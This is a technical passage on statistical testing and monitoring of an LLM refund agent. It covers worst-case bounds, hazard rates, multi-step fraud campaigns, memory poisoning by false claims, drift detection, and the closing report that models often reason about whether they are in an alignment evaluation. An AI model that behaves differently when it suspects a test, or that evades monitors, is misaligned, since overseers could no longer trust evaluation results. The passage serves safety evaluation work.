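Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, apply the same worst-case reasoning to events within a single run. Their monitor checks an agent's actions before it carries them out. Suppose an agent wants to combine two files and send them to an outsider. The first contains sensitive data with probability 90%, but the agent has passed it through a redaction tool that fails 10% of the time. The second contains sensitive data with probability 20%. If these events are independent, the risk of a leak is

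0.09 + 0.20 − 0.09 × 0.20 = 27.2%

In the worst case, the tool fails only when the first file is sensitive, and never when the second file is. The risk is then 10% + 20% = 30%. A monitor that blocks actions at 30% risk would stop this action, but would let it through if it calculated the risk as though the events were independent.

The difference can be much larger. An agent might run the same redaction tool twice on one file. If the tool misses a name the first time, it will miss it again, so the probability of missing the name stays at p, but assuming independence would give p². The shop would wrongly assume independence if it ran the same fraud check twice on a payment and multiplied the failure rates.

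The exact calculation doubles in size with each additional fact about the run, so the monitor uses an approximation that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues prove that the approximation never falls below the true worst case. The approximation can be too high, and the monitor then blocks some harmless actions.

These methods allow any correlation between agents or between events in a run, but they need rates as inputs. Both get these rates from Clopper–Pearson intervals, which require independent missions or independent trials of each tool. A similar worst-case bound for the test runs would not be useful, because if the shop allows for any correlation between them, 10,000 clean runs could all be copies of one observation. One clean observation shows only that the malfunction probability is at most 95%.

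### Randomising and counting by batch

The shop therefore has to design its test so that the runs are independent. Each run should draw a new customer request and start a new session, with an empty memory and fresh copies of the order and payment databases. The shop should spread the runs over the hours and days when customers write, so that server conditions vary as they will in use. It should also mix runs of the 24 configurations in random order. If it tested one configuration on Monday and the next on Tuesday, a server fault on Monday could look like a fault in the first configuration. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider their own fixed order a weakness and say they would mix the conditions if they repeated the experiment.

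The shop can still send the same customers to all 24 configurations, which makes comparisons between them fairer, but it has to use different customers for each run of a given configuration.

When some sharing is unavoidable, the shop can count batches instead of runs. A batch could be all the runs in one hour or all the runs with one customer script. If the batches are independent, the number of batches with at least one malfunction follows a binomial distribution, however strongly the runs within a batch depend on each other. If the batches are also of equal size, the probability that a random run malfunctions is at most the probability that its batch contains a malfunction, so an upper bound on the batch probability also holds for the run probability. If 4 of 1,000 batches contain a malfunction, the upper bound on the malfunction probability per run is 0.91%, the same as for 4 malfunctions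 in 1,000 independent runs.

Counting this way works best with many small batches. To certify a bound of 1%, the shop needs 299 batches without a malfunction, and one run in each is enough. With batches of 100 runs, even a good agent can easily fail, because at a malfunction probability of 0.1% per run, almost one batch in ten contains a malfunction if the runs are independent.

The sequential test that Bhardwaj and colleagues use relaxes the independence requirement in another way. It allows any dependence on earlier missions, as long as a system below the required success rate never has a chance of success above that rate on its next mission.

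The shop can also check its results for dependence. With 100 batches of 100 independent runs and a malfunction probability of 1%, the number of malfunctions per batch has a variance of about 1. If ρ is 0.05, the variance is about 5.9, and a few batches will contain most of the malfunctions. This check gives no information if no run malfunctions. It also cannot detect a cause that stayed the same throughout the test, such as a model version or an error in the prompt that all the simulated customers share.

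## Finite horizons and longer use

Even if all runs are independent, the shop's estimate and its bound cover only the first 40 steps. The step limit gives every run a definite result of 0 or 1, but if 299 runs reach step 40 without a malfunction, the shop still has no direct evidence about step 41.

How much this matters depends on how many requests are still open at step 40, since a request that has ended can't malfunction later. The shop can bound the probability of malfunction over any number of steps by counting every open run as a malfunction. Suppose 4 of 1,000 runs malfunction and 2 others are still open at step 40. Counting those 2 as malfunctions raises the one-sided 95% bound from 0.91% to 1.18%, which is enough to miss the target.

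The shop could also enforce the limit by having its software close every request after step 40 and pass it to a human. This doesn't help with an agent that has to work for weeks, and it doesn't stop a customer from opening another request.

### Sets of states that a run cannot leave

For an agent with no natural end, the property is *unbounded*, written `F "malfunction"` without the `<=40`. The tester can record a 1 as soon as a malfunction occurs, but can record a 0 only after learning that a malfunction has become impossible.

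In a finite Markov chain, this happens when the run enters a *bottom strongly connected component* that contains no malfunction. This is a set of states in which the chain can get from each state to every other, and no transition leads outside. An absorbing state is the smallest example. A run of a finite chain eventually enters some bottom strongly connected component with probability 1. But a tester who sees only the run can't tell a set without exits from one with a rare exit that the run has not yet taken.

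Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, solve this problem for chains whose smallest transition probability, p_min, has a known lower bound. If some state in the set has an exit, the run takes it with probability at least p_min on each visit. The chance of k visits without taking it is therefore at most

(1 − p_min)^k

With p_min = 0.01, 500 visits to every state in the set reduce this chance to 0.7%. An older method calculated the necessary run length in advance, using a bound that grows like (1/p_min)ⁿ for n states, which is 10²⁰ for ten states.

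A run can look trapped several times before it really is, so the algorithm of Daca and colleagues requires more visits for each new set. For the i-th set, every state needs

(i + log₂(1/δ)) / log₂(1/(1 − p_min))

visits. The chance of wrongly accepting the i-th set is then at most δ/2ⁱ, and these chances add up to at most δ. With p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.1%, the first set needs 757 visits to each state, and each later set needs about 69 more.

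When the algorithm stops a run too early, it scores the run 0 even though it might still have malfunctioned. This makes the estimate too low by up to δ on average. To certify a 1% limit with δ = 0.1%, the shop would need a bound of 0.9% from its counts.

On one benchmark with 1.7 × 10¹⁵ states, the algorithm finished in 31 seconds, while exhaustive checking and two other statistical methods ran out of time. But the algorithm ran out of time on a chain of 39 states in which runs often look trapped, while exhaustive checking took two seconds.

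### Why a finite sample is not enough

Kueffner and colleagues use a coin to explain why outside information is needed. Over endless tosses, the probability that it ever lands heads is 1 if heads has any chance at all, and 0 if it has none. No finite series of tails can rule out a very small chance of heads.

The same argument applies to an agent's *hazard*, the probability of a malfunction at the next step, given none so far. Suppose the shop observes ten million steps without a malfunction. If the hazard is the same at every step, it is at most about 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence. An agent with a constant hazard of 1 in 10 million would complete ten million steps without a malfunction 37% of the time, yet it is certain to malfunction eventually. The only safe upper bound on the unbounded probability is therefore still 100%, however many steps without a malfunction the shop observes.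 According to Kueffner and colleagues, a general guarantee for unbounded properties requires knowing either which transitions are possible or a lower bound on their probabilities.

For a language-model agent, a useful lower bound on transition probabilities is hard to find. A model that samples from its full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives every token a positive probability, but the least likely token has a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, and a step of 100 tokens can have a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. Even a bound of 1 in 100,000 would require about 460,000 visits to each state for 99% confidence, and an agent whose state includes a growing conversation never visits the same state twice. There is also no known smallest probability for customers' messages.

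A fitted chain does have a smallest transition probability, but using it as p_min gives a guarantee about the fitted chain only.

Most operators don't need a guarantee for all time. A shop might ask about the next 10,000 steps. If the hazard stays constant at 3 in 10 million per step, the probability of a malfunction over that period is 0.3%.

### Extrapolating from a constant hazard

If the hazard is h at every step, the probability of a malfunction within t steps is 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ. A tester can estimate h from short runs and then calculate the probability for a run of any length. The result can be too high or too low.

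Suppose half of all runs have a hazard of 0 and the other half have a hazard of 2% per step, perhaps because the customer disputes a delivery. Within 10 steps, 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) = 9.15% of runs malfunction. A constant hazard of 0.95% for every run would give the same figure at step 10, but would give 61.7% by step 100. The true figure at step 100 is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) = 43.4%, and it can never exceed 50%. Risky runs drop out as they malfunction, so they make up only 12% of the runs that survive 100 steps. The average hazard among surviving runs therefore falls from 1% to 0.23%, although no run's own hazard changes.

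Now suppose that every run has a hazard of 0.001 for 40 steps and 0.005 after that, perhaps because the conversation has grown too long for the model to handle well. In a 40-step test, 3.9% of runs malfunction. Extrapolating to step 400 gives 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ = 33%. The truth is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰ × 0.995³⁶⁰ = 84%

If each run has a constant hazard but the hazards differ between runs, the average hazard always falls or stays level. If the average rises, the hazard must be rising within at least some runs. If it falls, the tester can't tell whether individual runs are getting safer or the risky ones are dropping out.

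A Markov chain is based on a similar assumption, that its transition probabilities never change. As a result, the hazard among open requests in the four-state chain settles at 0.83% within about six steps. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* treats constant transition probabilities as an assumption to be tested, but a test can only use recorded steps.

The shop can avoid assuming a constant hazard within its test by estimating the hazard separately at each step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for the step at which an agent chooses to end an episode. With h(t) for the hazard at step t, the model is

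log(h(t) / (1 − h(t))) = αₜ + β·x

where αₜ is a separate number for each step and β·x adds the effects of the experimental conditions. Episodes that reach the limit of 20 steps are *censored*: they count as survivors at every step up to 20 and contribute nothing after that. The model has no α₂₁, so it gives no forecast for step 21.

### Evidence from long agent tasks

Most of the published evidence is about agents failing at tasks rather than doing something forbidden. Much of it also measures a task's length by the time a human needs instead of the number of steps the agent takes.

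METR measures an agent's *time horizon*, the length of task that the agent completes with a given probability. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard, meaning a constant rate of failure per minute that a human would need for the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, so one that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The horizon for 80% success should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the horizon for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that models' 80% horizons were generally 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them 3.1 times shorter.

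In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. A new analysis had fitted the *Weibull* curve to the same kind of data. With t for a task's length and s for a scale that depends on the agent, this curve gives the probability of success as

exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

The hazard falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fitted slightly better still. The Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. The data aren't enough to choose between the two curves, so any estimate of the 99% horizon depends on which one is used.

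The falling hazard could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord noted in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this explanation can't be excluded. Any log-logistic curve with a slope of at most 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or even from tasks whose hazards rise.

Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty Z, and the agent completes it with probability exp(−Z·(t/s)ᵏ). If two runs are independent once the task is fixed, both succeed with probability

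exp(−2Z·(t/s)ᵏ)

The probability that an agent succeeds twice in a row on a task equals the probability that it succeeds once on a task with the same Z that is 2^(1/k) times as long. If the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, the tester can average over tasks, plot both probabilities against task length, and estimate k from the distance between the two curves. With k = 1, an agent completes one-hour tasks twice in a row as often as it completes two-hour tasks once. With k = 2, the equivalent single task takes 1.41 hours.

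Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data. No model's 95% interval was entirely in the range for a falling hazard. When Zhao compared runs launched at different times, the intervals were entirely in the range for a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older release, and for three of the five leading models in the newer release for which the comparison was possible. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and only tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated, none of ten models had an interval entirely in that range.

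Even the clearer results assume that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that goes on for another hour. METR's data can't test this, because METR never observed the same task at two lengths. A value of k above 1 may only mean that long tasks are harder for agents than the time humans take on them suggests.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 tasks in 23,392 runs. With the standard agent program, the average success rate was 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes, and 52.1% on longer tasks. They conclude that success falls faster than a constant hazard predicts.

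Their numbers don't support this as a general claim. In one of their examples, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks. They treat the 30-to-120-minute tasks as four times as long, which predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴ = 33%, and the model completed only 22.2%. But those tasks take people at least six times as long as the shortest ones, which lowers the prediction to 0.758⁶ = 19% or less. Even with a factor of four, the same calculation for all ten models predicts an average of 45.6%, below the observed 50.5%.

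The length groups also contain different tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence of what happens as a single run continues. The time a task takes people was also a poor predictor of how many steps an agent needed. Some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25.

Khanal and colleagues also looked for "meltdowns", points where an agent's choice of tools suddenly becomes disorderly. DeepSeek V3 had them in 4% of runs on the shortest tasks and 19% on the longest, where the median onset was step 17. A ten-step test would have missed most of those meltdowns. The two models with the most meltdowns on the longest tasks also scored best on those tasks, so meltdowns are not the same as failures.

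The best evidence for a rising hazard comes from an experiment that controlled the length of the task directly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns, which corresponds to an average hazard of at least 4.5% per turn. (The first turn is a little easier, because the total starts at zero.)

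To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length alone reduced it somewhat. It fell further as they inserted more errors. The largest models they tested this way, with over 200 billion parameters, lost almost no accuracy from length alone, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy.

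Earlier errors can't explain a model's first error, but they can contribute to a malfunction, because an agent can make many small mistakes before it does anything forbidden. If the refund agent misreads an order in step 5 and that makes further misreadings more likely, the hazard of a forbidden refund can rise throughout the conversation.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less inclined to continue a pattern, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns helps. Removing earlier turns from the history also reduced the effect in models without such reasoning. A modern refund agent may therefore be less vulnerable, but the models were tested on adding numbers, which is far simpler than dealing with a customer who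 lies. The evidence doesn't justify extrapolating along any particular curve beyond the tested horizon, so an agent that will run for 400 steps needs to be tested over 400 steps.

### From one run to a campaign

Long use can also consist of many short attempts. If every request from a fraudster had an independent 1% chance of producing a forbidden refund, 69 requests would give a 50% chance of at least one. The requests are probably not independent, because the fraudster can learn from each refusal and the agent may remember earlier conversations.

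*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates the risk of such a *campaign* from tests of single steps. It divides a harmful task into *milestones* that an agent must pass in order. Testers prepare a state just before each milestone, start the agent there several times, and record whether it passes. A "clean sheet" is a record with no successes. The method comes from tests of dangerous capabilities, in which the agent itself pursues the harmful goal. It also fits a fraudster who must get the refund agent to accept a false claim, skip the identity check, raise the refund limit and pay.

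The risk of a campaign depends heavily on what a failed attempt erases. Suppose there are four milestones with success probabilities p₁ to p₄, and the campaign allows B attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If every failure sends the fraudster back to the beginning, success requires four passes in a row. Such a series can end at attempt 4, 5 and so on up to B, which leaves B − 3 possible windows. Each window succeeds with probability at most p₁p₂p₃p₄, so by the union bound

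probability of success ≤ (B − 3) · p₁p₂p₃p₄

If the fraudster keeps every milestone, the four passes can fall on any four of the *B* attempts, so there are far more ways to choose them. In general, if checkpoints divide *k* milestones into *a* segments, the number of windows is the binomial coefficient "*B* − *k* + *a* choose *a*".

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a published record in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They ask how long a campaign can be if its probability of success must stay below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. They need the largest product p₁p₂p₃p₄ of the success probabilities for which 40 failures in 40 runs would still have a probability of at least 2.5%. The product is largest when all four probabilities are equal, so (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 8.8% and a product of 0.00602%. The middle row below gives the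 result of the same formula for a checkpoint after the second milestone.

| What a failure erases | Possible windows in B attempts | Longest campaign certified at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | B − 3 | 169 attempts |
| Progress since a checkpoint halfway | (B − 2)(B − 3)/2 | 20 attempts |
| Nothing but the attempt | B(B − 1)(B − 2)(B − 3)/24 | 9 attempts |

The union bound is slightly conservative. An exact calculation raises the last figure to 10 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof raises the first to 185. For the refund agent, which row applies might depend on the memory setting. If each request starts afresh, a failed attempt erases all of the fraudster's progress, but if the agent remembers a claim it has already accepted, the fraudster keeps part of that progress.

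The difference grows with the length of the campaign. To certify a risk of at most 0.01% over a million attempts, testers need about 1,200 failed test runs if every failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if progress is kept. When success is rare, the best plan divides the runs equally among the milestones that still limit the campaign. If a checkpoint protects three milestones and only one remains, a long enough campaign is almost certain to pass it, so testing that milestone adds little.

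The calculation can also account for steps that always succeed, such as a scripted login. A failure later in the same segment wastes the attempts spent on those steps, which leaves fewer chances to finish. In one example with six steps, three of which always succeed, accounting for them reduces the test runs needed for a 100-attempt campaign from 78 to 63.

All these results require that nobody can skip a milestone or take another route, and that progress is kept after a failure only where the model allows it. The number of test runs must be fixed in advance, and a single success voids the certificate. The most demanding condition is that, after every possible history of the campaign, the probability of passing the next milestone is no higher than the probability measured in the tests. The tests don't check this condition, which fails if the fraudster improves with practice or if the prepared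 states are harder than the ones a real campaign reaches. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that estimates from milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

A counterexample in the paper shows that limiting the average probability is not enough. Before each campaign, a hidden coin lands heads with probability r. If it lands heads, every attempt in that campaign succeeds; otherwise, every attempt fails. Tests that start a fresh campaign each time measure a success probability of r at each milestone. With two milestones, two attempts and progress kept between attempts, the model predicts that the campaign succeeds with probability r², but the true probability is r. If r is 5%, the model predicts only 0.25%.

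With four milestones and r = 8.8%, this hidden coin would produce no successes in 40 runs 2.5% of the time. The campaign's true risk would be 8.8%, and a successful campaign would need only four attempts. Forty failed runs of the *complete* task would also give a bound of 8.8% at the same confidence, so without the condition on histories, splitting the task into milestones gains nothing. In practice, the hidden coin could be whether the fraudster knows a phrase that gets past the agent's checks at every stage.

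The shop can avoid the condition by treating a whole campaign as one run. If 299 independent simulated fraudsters each make 169 attempts and none gets a forbidden refund, the probability that a campaign succeeds is at most 1%, with 95% confidence, whatever the agent remembers. This takes 50,531 attempts instead of 40, and the bound covers only the kinds of fraudster the shop has simulated.

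## Systems that change between testing and use

Every bound so far, including the one for simulated fraudsters, describes the refund agent and its customers as they were during the test. It applies to the live shop only if nothing relevant changes afterwards.

A system is *stationary* if its probabilities stay the same over time. For the shop, this means that a run next month has the same malfunction probability as a run in the test. (Textbooks on Markov chains usually call fixed transition probabilities "time-homogeneous" and use "stationary" for a distribution over states that no longer changes.)

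An agent can be stationary even if it words every reply differently, but it is not stationary if its provider replaces the model, even if its replies had been identical until then. Malfunction counts vary by chance even when nothing has changed, but 10 malfunctions in one batch of 1,000 runs and 30 in another would give the shop good evidence of a change. Chance alone would split 40 malfunctions at least that unevenly only about once in 450 times.

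### Adding the change to the state

A chain with fixed probabilities can describe a changing system if its state includes whatever changes, but collecting enough data for the larger chain is difficult.

| What changes | What the state must include | Cost in data |
|---|---|---|
| Model or prompt | The version | A new test for every version |
| Memory carried between runs | The contents of the memory | Runs that start from the memories found in use |
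| Model weights, if the agent learns in use | The weights | A new test for every saved version, since the weights never return to an earlier state |
| Customers and fraudsters who adapt | What they know and plan to do | Unknown, because nobody can record it |
| Whether the model suspects a test | The suspicion | Runs without suspicion, which tests may rarely produce |

*Updates* are the simplest case, because each version is a new configuration. If the shop changes the prompt every week and wants 95% confidence that none of the year's 52 approved versions exceeds the 1% limit, each version needs 692 clean runs, or 35,984 in all. The shop can also ask its provider to keep the model version fixed, so that it can at least decide when to test again.

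An update meant to make the agent safer also needs a new test. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This result comes from a single study and, according to the survey, needs replication. But it is a reason not to estimate a new monitor's effect by deleting the payments it would have blocked from old records.

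*Memory* can make an agent more likely to malfunction the longer it is used. Suppose a run that starts with a clean memory has a 0.5% chance of malfunctioning and a 0.2% chance of leaving a fraudster's false claim in the memory. Once the claim is there, every later run has a 5% chance of malfunctioning.

| Earlier requests | Chance that the memory contains a false claim | Malfunction probability of the next run |
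|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 0.93% |
| 100 | 18.1% | 1.32% |
| 500 | 63.2% | 3.35% |

If every test run starts with an empty memory, the test measures only the first row. Even well-designed tests of single requests have this flaw, because independent runs require fresh memories. If the chain's state includes whether the memory is clean, the chain's probabilities are fixed again, and the shop can calculate every row from three numbers. However, with ten such yes-or-no facts the memory has 1,024 possible states, and if it stores free text, hardly any state occurs twice.

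The shop can limit the problem by clearing the memory after every 50 requests. In this example, the malfunction probability then never exceeds 0.92% and averages 0.71%. To check that the average is at most 1% without modelling the memory, the shop can start 299 separate agents with empty memories, give each a random number of earlier requests from 0 to 49, and score only the next request. The scored runs are independent, so if none of the 299 malfunctions, the average is at most 1% with 95% confidence. Including the earlier requests, this test takes about 7,600 requests instead of 299.

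*Learning in use* changes the weights, and no engineer can estimate a separate row of probabilities for every setting of billions of weights, but a model can use much coarser states. *Markov's Models of AI Systems Availability Considering Re-learning Processes*, by Kharchenko, Ponochovnyi and Zemlianko, describes a system that is fully working, partly working, failed or retraining. Its extended model adds a new copy of these states after retraining, with slower data drift (the rate falls from 0.01 to 0.007 and then to 0.006). The larger chain can therefore represent a changing AI system while its own rates stay fixed.

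In the long run, the system is available 89.3% of the time in the simple model and 90.0% in the extended one. These figures follow from rates that Kharchenko and colleagues assumed, so they aren't evidence that retraining helps a real system. The model also has no state for an undetected fault.

The paper's main conclusion, that retraining limits availability more than anything else, probably comes from a mix-up of units. The paper gives the planned retraining rate as 0.033 and describes it as once a month, which is right if the rate is per day. But its repair rates are per hour, and at 0.033 per hour the system would retrain every 30 hours. With a true monthly rate, the simple model's equations give an availability of 94.2%, and the system spends about as much time failed as retraining.

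Customers can change the malfunction probability while the agent stays the same. Suppose one request in 1,000 uses a trick that gets a forbidden refund 40% of the time, and other requests get one 0.4% of the time. The overall probability is 0.44%. If somebody posts the trick on a forum and its share of requests rises to 5%, the probability becomes 2.38%. To account for this change, a fixed chain would need to include how fraudsters learn about tricks and choose among them. The shop can instead leave the fraudster's choice open, as in a Markov decision process, and calculate the worst case. For this trick, the worst case is 40% however popular it becomes, but the shop can't use that figure to predict how many forbidden refunds to expect.

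### Bounding the effect of a small change

If an update is small, the shop might want to keep its old estimate and add a safety margin. The margin depends on how much the update changes the probabilities at each step. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose that, in every state, the update changes the distribution of the next step by at most η in this distance.

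Now imagine running the old and new versions side by side, with their random draws paired so that they take the same step as often as possible. The best pairing makes them differ at a given step with probability at most η. If they have taken the same steps so far, they are in the same state, so they stay together for c steps with probability at least (1 − η)^c. One run can malfunction without the other only if they separate. Therefore

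|new malfunction probability − old malfunction probability| ≤ 1 − (1 − η)^c

With η = 0.001 and c = 40, the limit is 3.9 percentage points, almost four times the shop's target. An update that changes each step's probabilities by a tenth of a percentage point could therefore turn a safe configuration into one that fails the test by a wide margin.

The formula assumes that every run lasts all 40 steps. Most refund requests end sooner, and two runs can't separate after both have ended the same way. The probability of separating is therefore also at most η times the old version's average number of steps, which is 6.8 for the four-state chain.

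| Largest shift per step, η | Limit if all runs last 40 steps | Limit if runs average 6.8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.40 points | 0.07 points |
| 0.001 | 3.9 points | 0.68 points |
| 0.01 | 33 points | 6.8 points |

An update can come very close to these limits. One that adds 0.001 to the chance of a malfunction at every step of the four-state chain, and subtracts the same amount from the chance of success in the working state and of recovery in the degraded state, raises the total malfunction probability with no step limit from 4.55% to 5.22%. Most updates do less damage because they also move probability between harmless outcomes. For example, a new prompt that makes the agent write "Hello" instead of "Hi" has a large η but may not affect refunds.

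This makes the bound hard to use for language models. To guarantee η = 0.001 for a step of 100 tokens, the shop would need to know that each token's distribution shifts by no more than about 0.00001. It can calculate this shift along recorded conversations if it has both versions' token probabilities, but the shift must also stay this small in unrecorded conversations. The calculation might justify keeping an estimate after a tiny change in how the server rounds numbers. After a change of base model, the limit would be close to 100 percentage points, so the shop would have to test again.

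The same argument applies to a change in the operational profile. If the share of requests that start in the degraded state rises from 10% to 20%, the distribution of start states has shifted by 0.1, so the malfunction probability can rise by at most 10 percentage points. In the four-state chain, it rises by 1.4. If the shop knows which part of the profile changed, recalculating with the new proportions is much more informative than adding the worst-case margin.

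### What sequential bounds keep under drift

The sequential tests described earlier rely on a hypothetical gambler whose money grows only if the system does better than some limit. The argument still holds if the probabilities change, but its conclusion is weaker.

Bhardwaj and colleagues use such a test in their August 2026 paper to certify that a system of agents succeeds often enough. The gambler starts with 1, and after each mission multiplies this stake by

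1 + λ · (y − p₀)

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, p₀ is the success rate that the system has to beat, and λ is the size of the bet. The system earns its certificate when the stake reaches 20. If its chance of success on the next mission never exceeds p₀, whatever happened before, the probability that it ever earns a certificate is at most 5%.

To check the program, Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated 8,000 sequences of 500 missions with a true success rate of exactly 80%, equal to p₀, so any certificate was false. The worst of the six bet sizes they tried produced a certificate in 4.71% of sequences, just under the permitted 5%. The success rate never changed in this simulation, so the evidence that the test tolerates drift comes from the proof, not the simulation.

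The paper also reports that the average time to a certificate ranged from 14.6 missions with the largest bet to 403.9 with the smallest, and concludes that a poor choice of bet can make certification 28 times slower. But these times come from the same simulation, so they measure how quickly *false* certificates appeared. With the largest bet, 14 successes in a row earn a certificate, and a single failure removes 99% of the stake. A system with an 80% success rate has a 4.4% chance of 14 straight successes, which matches the simulated rate. A good system with a 95% success rate would pass its first 14 missions only 49% of the time. After an early failure, its stake would tend to shrink, and it might never earn a certificate.

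Formally, a certificate rules out only that the success probability was at or below p₀ on *every* mission. With a constant bet size, a stronger conclusion is possible. The shop's own sequential test is an example: it multiplies its ratio by 1.00505 after a clean run and by 0.5 after a malfunction, and accepts at 20. Let pᵢ be the malfunction probability of run i, given everything that happened before it. The ratio's average multiplier at run i is then

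mᵢ = 1 + 0.505 · (0.01 − pᵢ)

Dividing the ratio by the product of all the mᵢ gives the money of a gambler in a fair game. The probability that this money ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the pᵢ up to some run average 1% or more, the mᵢ average at most 1. Positive numbers that average at most 1 have a product of at most 1, so the shop's ratio is no larger than the gambler's money. The probability that the ratio is ever 20 or more while the average pᵢ so far is 1% or more is therefore at most 5%.

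If the test accepts at run 595 after no malfunctions, the shop can be 95% confident that the malfunction probability averaged less than 1% over those 595 runs, even if it changed from run to run. This is useful for judging past runs, for example in an audit, but it gives no bound on the probability at run 596. The average can also be low when the current probability is high. If the probability was 0.5% for 900 runs and then 5% for the next 100, the average is 0.95%.

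Bhardwaj and colleagues designed their certificate to be permanent. In one check, a system earned the certificate at mission 14, then failed 340 missions in a row and kept it. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits how often the program ever issues a false certificate. But an operator who reads the certificate as a description of the system's current condition would be badly misled. The certificate needs to show when it was issued, and the operator needs a separate way to detect when the system has changed.

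### Relearning and change detection

One option is to keep fitting the model while the agent is in use, as AgentGuard does. The updated model reflects a change more slowly if it keeps more old data.

Suppose the malfunction probability jumps from 0.5% to 2% after 100,000 requests. An estimate based on all requests since launch will pass 1%, on average, only after another 50,000 requests. An estimate based on the latest 1,000 requests will pass it after about 334, but is much less precise. With 10 malfunctions in 1,000 requests, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.48% to 1.83%, so the shop couldn't tell whether the agent meets its target.

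A *change-point detector* looks for the point when old data stopped being relevant, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a fixed window. Interval change-point detection for Markov chains applies this to models whose transition probabilities are ranges, so that the ranges don't stay at outdated values after a sudden change.

The classic detector is the *cumulative sum* test, which E. S. Page published in 1954. To watch for a rise from 0.5% to 2%, the shop keeps a score that starts at zero. After each request it adds

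- ln(0.02/0.005) = 1.386 if the agent paid a forbidden refund
- ln(0.98/0.995) = −0.0152 if it did not

and resets the score to zero whenever it becomes negative. An alarm at a score of ln(10,000) = 9.21 guarantees that, while the probability stays at 0.5%, false alarms come at least 10,000 requests apart on average. The resets prevent months of good results from delaying the alarm.

Each malfunction adds 1.386 to the score, so the score can exceed the alarm level of 9.21 by at most that amount. The average delay is therefore at most 9.21 + 1.386, divided by the average gain per request.

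| New malfunction probability | Average requests until the alarm | Forbidden refunds by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | at most 826 | 17 |
| 5% | at most 194 | 10 |
| 12% | at most 70 | 9 |

A rise to 1.1%, which also breaks the target, would typically take several thousand requests to detect. These delays apply only if the payment-log script recognises a forbidden refund immediately. If the shop learns of some only when an accountant reviews them a month later, that month adds to the delay. This method also doesn't help against a malfunction that must not happen even once, because it can detect a change only after malfunctions have occurred.

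The cautious monitor of Skurka and colleagues uses a range for each transition probability, so it can tolerate some change without relearning. Suppose the shop has seen 10 malfunctions in 100 steps from the degraded state, and uses the Clopper–Pearson interval of 4.9% to 17.6% as its range. If the true probability later rises from 10% to 15%, it is still within the range, and the monitor doesn't understate the risk from that transition. But Skurka and colleagues assume that the engineer knows all states and possible transitions. Wider ranges don't help if an update gives the agent a new way to pay refunds, because the model has no transition for it.

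*Toward Safe LLM Agents* concludes that monitoring during operation is the most mature way to enforce safety rules on LLM agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. Monitoring may therefore show that an agent's next action is safe without showing that the agent will still be safe next month.

### Models that recognise a test

Some systems may behave differently *because* someone is testing them. Their malfunction probability can then differ between testing and use even if the weights, prompt and tools are identical.

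Language models often reason about whether they are in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems easy to oversee are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

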